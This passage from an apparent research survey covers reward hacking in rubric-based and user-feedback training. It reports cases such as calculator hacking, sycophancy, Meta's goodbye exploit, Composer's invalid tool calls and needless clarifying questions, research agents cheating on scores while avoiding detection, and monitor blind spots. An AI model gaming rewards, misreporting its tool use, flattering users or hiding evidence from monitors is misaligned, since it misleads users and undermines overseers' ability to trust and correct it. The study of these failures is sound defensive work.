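RubricArmor tries to find a rubric's missing items before a policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so a reply that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

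The method alternates between an attack and a repair:

1. A model writes a reply that should pass every item despite a deliberate fault. The attack succeeds if the ordinary judge gives full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is present and serious.
2. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault. The method accepts the revision only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid items are intact.

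In the Paris example, the repair adds a check on the location. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. A memory of past attacks helps new repairs avoid undoing earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by how often they gave the better of two replies the higher score, averaged over nine sets of comparisons. The best earlier method was the one from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares excellent replies:

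| How the model writes the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.11% |
| Revises it after describing possible faults | 71.69% |
| Revises it after writing a passing reply with no deliberate fault | 72.80% |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

In the second row, where the model only described faults, the rubric barely improved on average and got worse on two of the nine sets of comparisons. Writing a faulty reply and checking it brought a much larger gain. However, both partial versions also left out the quality judge's confirmation, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the faulty replies and how much from checking them.

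The size of the gain depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On the JudgeBench benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which the main experiment used, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of items on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

The team also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but its lead was often small. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, it scored 33.6% against 31.9% for *Chasing the Tail* after adjusting for length. Without that adjustment, *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead, which suggests RubricArmor gained less from long replies. This is indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, since the team didn't track the training reward against a reference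 judge.

The attacks are also based on a model's predictions of what a policy might do. A real policy may never place Paris in Asia, and checking the location won't stop it from giving the wrong population. A general item against false statements would cover both errors but would be harder to judge. Developers could use attacks to repair the rubric before training, then read the policy's replies to find the faults that the attacks missed.

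### Detecting exploitation during training

Reference judges can reveal when to stop training, but running three of them at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy itself. They show the policy the rubric and let it write ten replies to each test prompt. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those replies without seeing the rubric:

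gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without seeing the rubric what it would write if it could see it. The reference judges gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38, so the policy still had much to learn.

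With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In all four main runs, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the highest reference score, and the correlation between the gap and the reference score was at least 0.91. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap is at its best, without using an outside judge.

The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, though. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The policy had come to answer more as it would if it could see the rubric, including any padding the rubric encouraged.

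Detectors are also hard to evaluate when nobody knows for certain which replies exploit the judge. CHERRL (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. According to *Rubric Dropout*, it gives the judge a known bias and then tries to detect when the policy exploits it. For example, if researchers make a judge favour replies with a certain phrase, they can count the replies that use it and check whether the detector flags the exploitation too early, too late or not at all. With Mahmoud and colleagues' method, by contrast, an apparent false alarm might be a mistake by the reference judges. A detector that finds a planted bias may still miss a natural one, which might be subtler and appear alongside real improvements.

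## Finding a new failure in ChatGPT conversations and deciding whether to train on it

Developers can test a detector with a planted bias, but they also need to find failures that nobody planted or predicted. Before releasing a model, OpenAI looks for such failures by having the model continue old ChatGPT conversations. The company published the idea in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and now calls it deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method and test it on models in the GPT-5 series.

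### Replaying old conversations

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each conversation off after that message and has the new model write the next reply. A program first removes account identifiers and personal information. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

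An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. Next, GPT-5 Thinking measures how often each listed failure occurs, using a separate grading prompt for each and considering only the latest reply. The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 failures, such as sexual content, invented tool results and false claims to be working in the background. After release, the team runs the same grading prompts on real traffic to check the forecasts.

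Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records in each group of conventional tests.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool only to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. For example, if a user asks what a 2019 salary is worth today, the model might use the browser tool to multiply the salary by an inflation figure from memory, then present the result as something it looked up. The answer may be right, but the user wrongly believes that a source supports it.

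OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so the audit could have caught the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because it is one success with a fairly common failure. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

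Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, and so attribute it to training, but they don't identify the reward responsible or describe a fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the failure as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A hypothetical rubric item such as "Does the model use the browser tool when the question needs current information?" could produce this failure. It would give credit for using the browser tool for a calculation, because it checks only whether the model called the tool.

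The definition OpenAI's judge applies can be rewritten as a yes-or-no question: "Does the model use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it performed a search?" The question needs both conditions because a model that openly uses the tool to do a sum has done nothing wrong.

The rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 35.2 for GPT-5.4. Whatever OpenAI changed after GPT-5.1 did not permanently fix the problem, which the company found out by continuing to ask the question about later models.

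### Searching conversations that nobody will read

At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 3.5% chance of seeing it at least once. The reviewer would have to read about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance. Finding failures this rare takes an automated search.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, shows how a developer can search a very large store of conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters similar summaries. A model names and describes each cluster, and similar clusters go into broader groups. Analysts see these descriptions and counts instead of the conversations. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters that come from too few people or conversations, and a model checks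 the remaining descriptions for personal information.

For such a search to group cases of calculator hacking together, the summaries would have to describe what the assistant did. If they describe what users asked for, the cases will be scattered among clusters about salaries, currencies and recipes. The privacy threshold can also hide rare failures. If a cluster needed 1,000 conversations, a failure at GPT-5.4's rate would appear only in a store of at least 2.8 million conversations.

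OpenAI grouped failures by behaviour when it tested GPT-5.5 on its own employees' coding sessions. A monitor flagged suspicious sessions, the team sorted them by the user's situation and the model's harmful action, and people reviewed the groups. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the resulting subcategories covered 86.4% of the flags. Subcategories that had become more common included treating existing work as the model's own, ignoring limits on which code to change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. Each of these is specific enough to become a rubric item.

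A monitor is less reliable for failures that its instructions don't name. OpenAI tested this by removing one category at a time from the monitor's prompt. Of the cases the monitor had originally rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these. OpenAI is adding a stage that sends unusual cases with lower ratings to human reviewers.

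### How well the forecasts worked

Across the GPT-5 models, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, got 7 right. The results for individual failures in GPT-5.4 varied much more (rates per 100,000 replies):

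| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Assuming no change since GPT-5.2 would have been much closer for calculator hacking. The simulation beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 failures, but its average error on the preregistered measure was no lower.

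To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any gap between the new replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed this.

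Failures that involve tools are particularly hard to simulate because a web page or codebase may have changed since the original conversation. For coding sessions, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it was then, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model trying to spot the real session was right only about half the time.

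OpenAI has reported simulated rates in its system cards since March 2026. The GPT-5.4 card concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, but calculator hacking tripled to about 1 reply in 2,800. The GPT-5.5 card reported a rise in fabricated facts but suggested that removing personal information from the conversations may have caused false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median simulation error of 1.2×, but this came from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so it measures how faithful the replay is rather than how accurate the forecasts are. The GPT-5.5 forecasts remain unchecked because OpenAI had changed its measurement process too much to compare them with real rates.

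Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data.

### The case for training on the question

Once a team can detect calculator hacking, the obvious next step is to penalise it in training, because the failure misleads people and measuring it alone won't stop it. The detection question already describes the fault precisely, unlike most model-written pitfall items.

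However, random conversations would make poor training data. If the policy writes eight replies to each prompt and 35 in every 100,000 replies fail, only about one in 350 groups of eight will contain a failure for the item to penalise. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 good reply in 1,000 would penalise about 100 good replies for every 35 bad ones.

The team would need prompts that provoke the failure, such as questions that combine arithmetic with current facts. If the policy failed on 20% of these, 83% of groups would contain both good and bad replies, and the judge's false alarms would matter much less.

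### The case for keeping it out of the reward

Once a question is used as a reward, it no longer independently measures the failure. Training favours any reply that gets a "no" from the judge, including one that has the same fault in a different form. For example, a policy penalised for calculator hacking might open an irrelevant web page before doing the sum. Because this counts as a search, the measured rate of calculator hacking would fall to zero while users still got unsourced answers.

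*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do research. Optimisation removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Training can also damage the evidence the judge relies on. For failures such as fabricated facts, OpenAI's judge reads the model's private reasoning, which may show that the model is making something up. If the reward depends on that reasoning, the model can improve its score by leaving this evidence out. Williams and colleagues warn that their method could stop working if models learned to hide their intentions, but they do not test whether training on their questions would cause this.

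It is better to train on one version of a detection question and keep another for evaluation. Refusing to train on any detection question would be too cautious, because it would leave users with a known fault in order to keep a clean measurement of it.

### Separate wordings and data

For calculator hacking, the two versions might look like this:

| | For training | For evaluation only |
|---|---|---|
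| Question | Does the reply present a calculation made with the browser tool as a search result? | When the reply claims to have looked something up, does a page the model opened support the claim? |
| Conversations | Selected prompts that provoke the failure | New random conversations |
| Judge | Sees the reply and tool calls | A different model that also sees the reasoning |

A policy that opens an irrelevant page would pass the training question but fail the evaluation question. A paraphrase of the training question would not have detected this failure, and a second question with the same judge might not have either. The versions have to differ in what counts as success, not just in wording.

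The evaluation set must also be large. With 100,000 new conversations, a fall from 35 cases to 18 would be about 2.4 times its standard error. With 10,000, the team would be comparing roughly four cases with two.

Even a question that is never used in the reward becomes a somewhat less independent test when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 150 training methods are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. A team that makes many such choices needs a final test that it hasn't used to make any of them.

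### Ten failures and the tests held back

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used separate tests in this way in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures in small open models. They gave the agents scores from three to five sets of public test questions per failure and kept one further test hidden. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias through fine-tuning.

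| Failure | What the model does | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | New questions with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a disguised harmful request | An unseen kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Tasks with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
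| Deception | States what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape its text | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Text adventures |
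| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, shares of 60%, 60% and 10% have a geometric mean of 33% and an ordinary average of 43%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one test.

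Most of the fixes were familiar techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, usually DPO. Methods against jailbreaks combined safety training with changes to the internal direction that controls refusal. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and about three quarters of all methods used text that the target model had written.

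For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. Moving from text to tasks with tools is a big change, whereas the power-seeking test only used different games from the same benchmark.

The team then used the hidden scores to choose one leading method for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios and another rates the target's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Improvement on a single benchmark did not lead to improvement on other tests, which is good evidence for training against several versions of a failure.

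A high score on the training targets still didn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. In a separate run on sycophancy, the agents had to propose more original methods. The winning method matched or beat the usual ones on the scores the agents were optimising but did worse on Petri.

The fixes also lowered scores for following exact instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a rule against methods that damaged general abilities, but with 200 test prompts they could detect only drops of at least about 11 to 13 points.

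Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans achieved 20%. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

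A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent retrained the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data while trying to avoid detection. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a confirmed case.

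All of this depends on having tests to optimise, and no public benchmark covered calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no test to optimise when a failure is new. In related work on automated research, Anthropic says the main bottleneck is designing measures that agents can improve on without overfitting. Audits of real conversations could supply the failures, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether their fixes reduced misbehaviour in real use.

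In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, close to the released version's 72%. The score came from Petri, which was the independent check in the main study but the target in this experiment. The 65% was also the best of more than 50 attempts, so a new test might well give a lower score.

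## Training on user ratings and live use: ChatGPT, Meta and Cursor

People who use a product often notice its failures before reviewers do. They click a thumbs-down, undo an edit or complain in their next message. A developer can turn these reactions into a reward without reading the conversations or writing a rubric, which saves a lot of work but leaves no written definition of a failure. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, have each described what happened when they trained on such reactions.

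### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

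The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the several rewards OpenAI already combined. Its other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory, the feature that carries information about a user between chats. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

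An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user with four months of savings plans to quit their job. The main reward scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.2 points in favour of the flattering reply. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores 0.1 points higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher and training pushes the policy towards it.

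OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate effect of each change, so the size of the thumbs reward's contribution is unknown. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model's scores on stored prompts looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the good results and released the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it.

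The live comparison was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI's live tests count thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them. If a model had learned to get more thumbs-up by flattering people, the flattery would improve its results in such a test.

OpenAI first promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it said it would also make sycophancy tests part of its release process, and that behaviour problems could block a release even when live tests looked good. It would give more weight to testers' impressions and release some updates to volunteers first.

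OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives scores on a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Without the starting rate, those percentages don't show how many replies were still sycophantic.

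OpenAI later added tests for a related problem, users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In April 2025, it was studying this reliance but had no test for it in the release process. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a model launched that October, introduced a set of test conversations for it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests for sycophancy.

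OpenAI also kept training on live signals. GPT-5 has a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a single kind of click, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply. Users press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and do so for about 1 reply in 1,000.

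The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot again in the second week. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the examples, because the model would have seen very few at the natural rate. To test the model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when each version had gone live. The correlation was strong, at 0.95, though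 with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate once a chatbot was trained to maximize them.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

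| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent many. According to the paper's introduction, the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell for both versions.

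The policy learned to exploit the reward by saying goodbye before the conversation was over. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The policy answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

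The strange goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version added them to about 20,800 more replies per million. If each one doubled the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would have produced about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more positive and bubbly tone, which Han and colleagues found to be the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is much harder to tell whether a warmer tone in those conversations is an improvement or a subtler exploit, and counting hearts doesn't distinguish the two.

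This could happen even if the reward model predicted hearts accurately, since real users did give more of them. A better predictor of hearts would not fix the problem, which resembles a rubric that omits something important. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The team tried filtering out the examples that taught it to penalise refusals, but the bias barely changed, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

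Their main fix was to lower the weight on the heart reward. The model trained with a moderate weight said "bye" more often than the baseline but didn't repeat it turn after turn. They also suggest, but didn't test, counting the heart reward only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. A rubric item could target the exploit directly: "Does the reply say goodbye when the user has given no sign of wanting to stop?" This wouldn't penalize appropriate farewells, whereas lowering the weight on hearts also weakens the useful part of the signal.

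### When only a few users rate

Ratings come from users who choose to give them, and those users may differ from the rest. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users are dissatisfied. If 6% of them leave a rating, and 2% of the 900 satisfied users do, the developer receives 6 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up. Thumbs-down then make up 25% of the ratings, although only 10% of users are dissatisfied.

A developer who knows the click rates can correct for this:

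true odds of dissatisfaction = odds in the ratings / (click rate of dissatisfied users / click rate of satisfied users)

Here the odds of dissatisfaction in the ratings are 6 to 18, or 1/3, but dissatisfied users click three times as often as satisfied ones, so the true odds are 1/9, or one dissatisfied user in ten. The developer can't work out the click rates from the ratings alone. They would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who never rate anything, whether they were satisfied, or have reviewers read a random sample of conversations.

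It is tempting to ignore the level and watch the trend, on the assumption that the bias stays the same. This table shows three ways for dissatisfaction in the ratings to fall from 25% to about 14%:

| What changed | Users dissatisfied | Dissatisfied users who click | Satisfied users who click | Thumbs-down share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 6% | 2% | 25% |
| The product improved | 5% | 6% | 2% | 14% |
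| A new design invites praise | 10% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Unhappy users stop bothering | 10% | 3% | 2% | 14% |

Only the first change is an improvement, but a graph of ratings would look the same for all three.

How selection effects influence training depends on how the algorithm compares replies. Meta's method has the policy write four replies to the same prompt and learns from the one that scores highest on its rewards. If people give more hearts in chats about relationships than in chats about spreadsheets, all four replies benefit equally and the difference cancels out. Selection effects are therefore most harmful when they are linked to something the policy can change in its reply, such as whether it says goodbye, because differences among the four replies do not cancel out.

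### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on what programmers do with code and how they respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The post is undated, but Daily Dose of DS places it in March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user might use several versions in a day.

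Speed matters because training too long on feedback about an older version can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues also say the signal is noisy and needs large batches of data.

Cursor doesn't publish the full reward. Part of it comes from the edits the agent makes, and the measures in Cursor's live comparison suggest what else the company values. With the trained version of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, and some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may come from the shorter wait.

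Cursor had used the method before on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer that they didn't want. This is a good result for a reward based on clicks. Accepting a line of code commits the programmer to using it, so it is harder for a model to get that click just by pleasing the user.

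Composer nevertheless learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Training therefore made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, which made invalid calls more likely. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures, so they never score better than a real attempt.

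In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing falls sharply if this isn't corrected. They caught the problem apparently by monitoring the edit rate rather than by reviewing conversations, and they changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't say how.

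A small penalty for asking a question would be better than treating every question as a failure, because a good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous. With a penalty of 0.4 in the example above, asking scores better on average than attempting the task only when the chance of success is below 30%, compared with 50% without a penalty. The penalty would still be the same for useful and pointless questions. A judge could separate them by answering "Does the agent ask for something that the request or the code already makes clear?", but somebody would first have to read the agent's questions to discover this problem.

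Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users are trying to get work done and notice when the model cheats. This depends on what users can see. Programmers soon notice an agent that won't edit their code, but they may miss a security flaw in an edit, which would then stay in the code and count as a success. And many users who are flattered don't regard it as a failure. Jackson and colleagues also argue that raising a reward that captures what users want must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help a developer find such a reward.

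### Verdicts and corrections in the next message

Most users never rate a reply, but anyone who continues the conversation sends another message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses that message as the training signal for OpenClaw, an agent that works on a person's own computer. A judge reads each reply with what came next, either the user's message or the output of a tool, and extracts two things.

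The first is a verdict of +1, −1 or 0. The judge gives +1 if the user thanks the agent or moves on to the next task, −1 if the user asks it to redo or change something, and 0 if the message is unclear. The second is a correction, which the judge writes only if the message contains useful information about what the agent should have done, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses this information into a hint of one to three sentences.

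A verdict applies to the whole reply, but a hint can show which words to change. The system adds the hint to the original request and recalculates how likely the same model would be to choose each word:

change = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the refund assistant from earlier sections wrote "30 days" and the customer replied that the order was from March, when the limit was 60. A hint to use the terms in force on the order date might lower the probability of "30" from 0.60 to 0.15 and raise that of "60" from 0.20 to 0.70. These are changes in log probability of −1.39 and +1.25, and the method limits each to between −1 and +1 for stability. Training then makes the model less likely to write "30" and more likely to write "60" even without the hint. A thumbs-down would only have made the whole reply less likely, including the parts that were right.

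The team tested the method with a language model playing three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the sessions needed before the agent met a user's preferences in its first reply three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, the agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions with verdicts and hints together, 14.1 with verdicts alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints alone probably did so badly because many messages don't contain one, even though a hint carries more information than a verdict.

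The full method compares less favourably with simpler methods. When each user had a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions, while Mem0, which stores notes about the user without any training, took 15.1. The preferences were also easy to detect from surface features of the text. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!" The student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, which a school or the company providing the agent might not want to support.

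Counting thanks as success is a serious weakness, because people often thank an assistant that has failed. In Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model practised 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated store and trained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one experiment, the judge decided from the simulated customer's reaction alone. Three of the five runs collapsed on the first day, after the model learned from one to three customers who said something like "thank you so much for trying" and left without a purchase, and from then on it bought almost nothing.

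A later judge first decided whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous judge. The 1.0% somewhat understates the new judge's error rate, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the recorded give-ups. For two weeks, four of the five new runs stayed fairly close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60 their performance had declined badly, which Kongsilp attributes to too few lessons rather than wrong ones.

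Reading a user's reaction carefully doesn't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a simulated customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers were simulated and the models were very small, so the percentage may not carry over to real products. The limitation does carry over, because a user misled by calculator hacking will also thank the model sincerely.

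### Why a correction makes a better item than a click

Wang and colleagues use each hint to train on the reply that prompted it. They don't turn hints into rubric items, but a developer could. When a customer gives a refund reply a thumbs-down, a reviewer has to guess whether they objected to the deadline, the tone, the length or the shop's policy, any of which might be the reason. A written correction often names the fault, so the reviewer has little left to do to write a rubric question about it. That question can then be used to score replies to customers who never complained.

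Corrections still need a reviewer, as these invented messages show:

| Customer's next message | What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I ordered in March, so I should have 60 days." | The shop's old terms confirm it | Add the item "Does the reply use the refund terms in force on the order date?" |
| "Please skip the other rules and just give me the date." | Many customers ask for the same thing | Add a penalty for describing rules that don't apply to the order |
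| "Call me Dr Patel." | Only this customer wants it | Save it as a personal preference |
| "No, I'm owed a full refund." | The policy doesn't allow one | Leave the reward alone |

The last row matters most. The judge instructions in OpenClaw-RL treat any request for a change as a sign that the reply was wrong. That rule would penalise the assistant for being right with this customer, and training on many such conversations would teach the model to give in. Training on unchecked written corrections could therefore produce the same sycophancy as training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

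A thumbs-down is still useful for choosing which conversations to review, alongside random ones.

### How products ask for feedback

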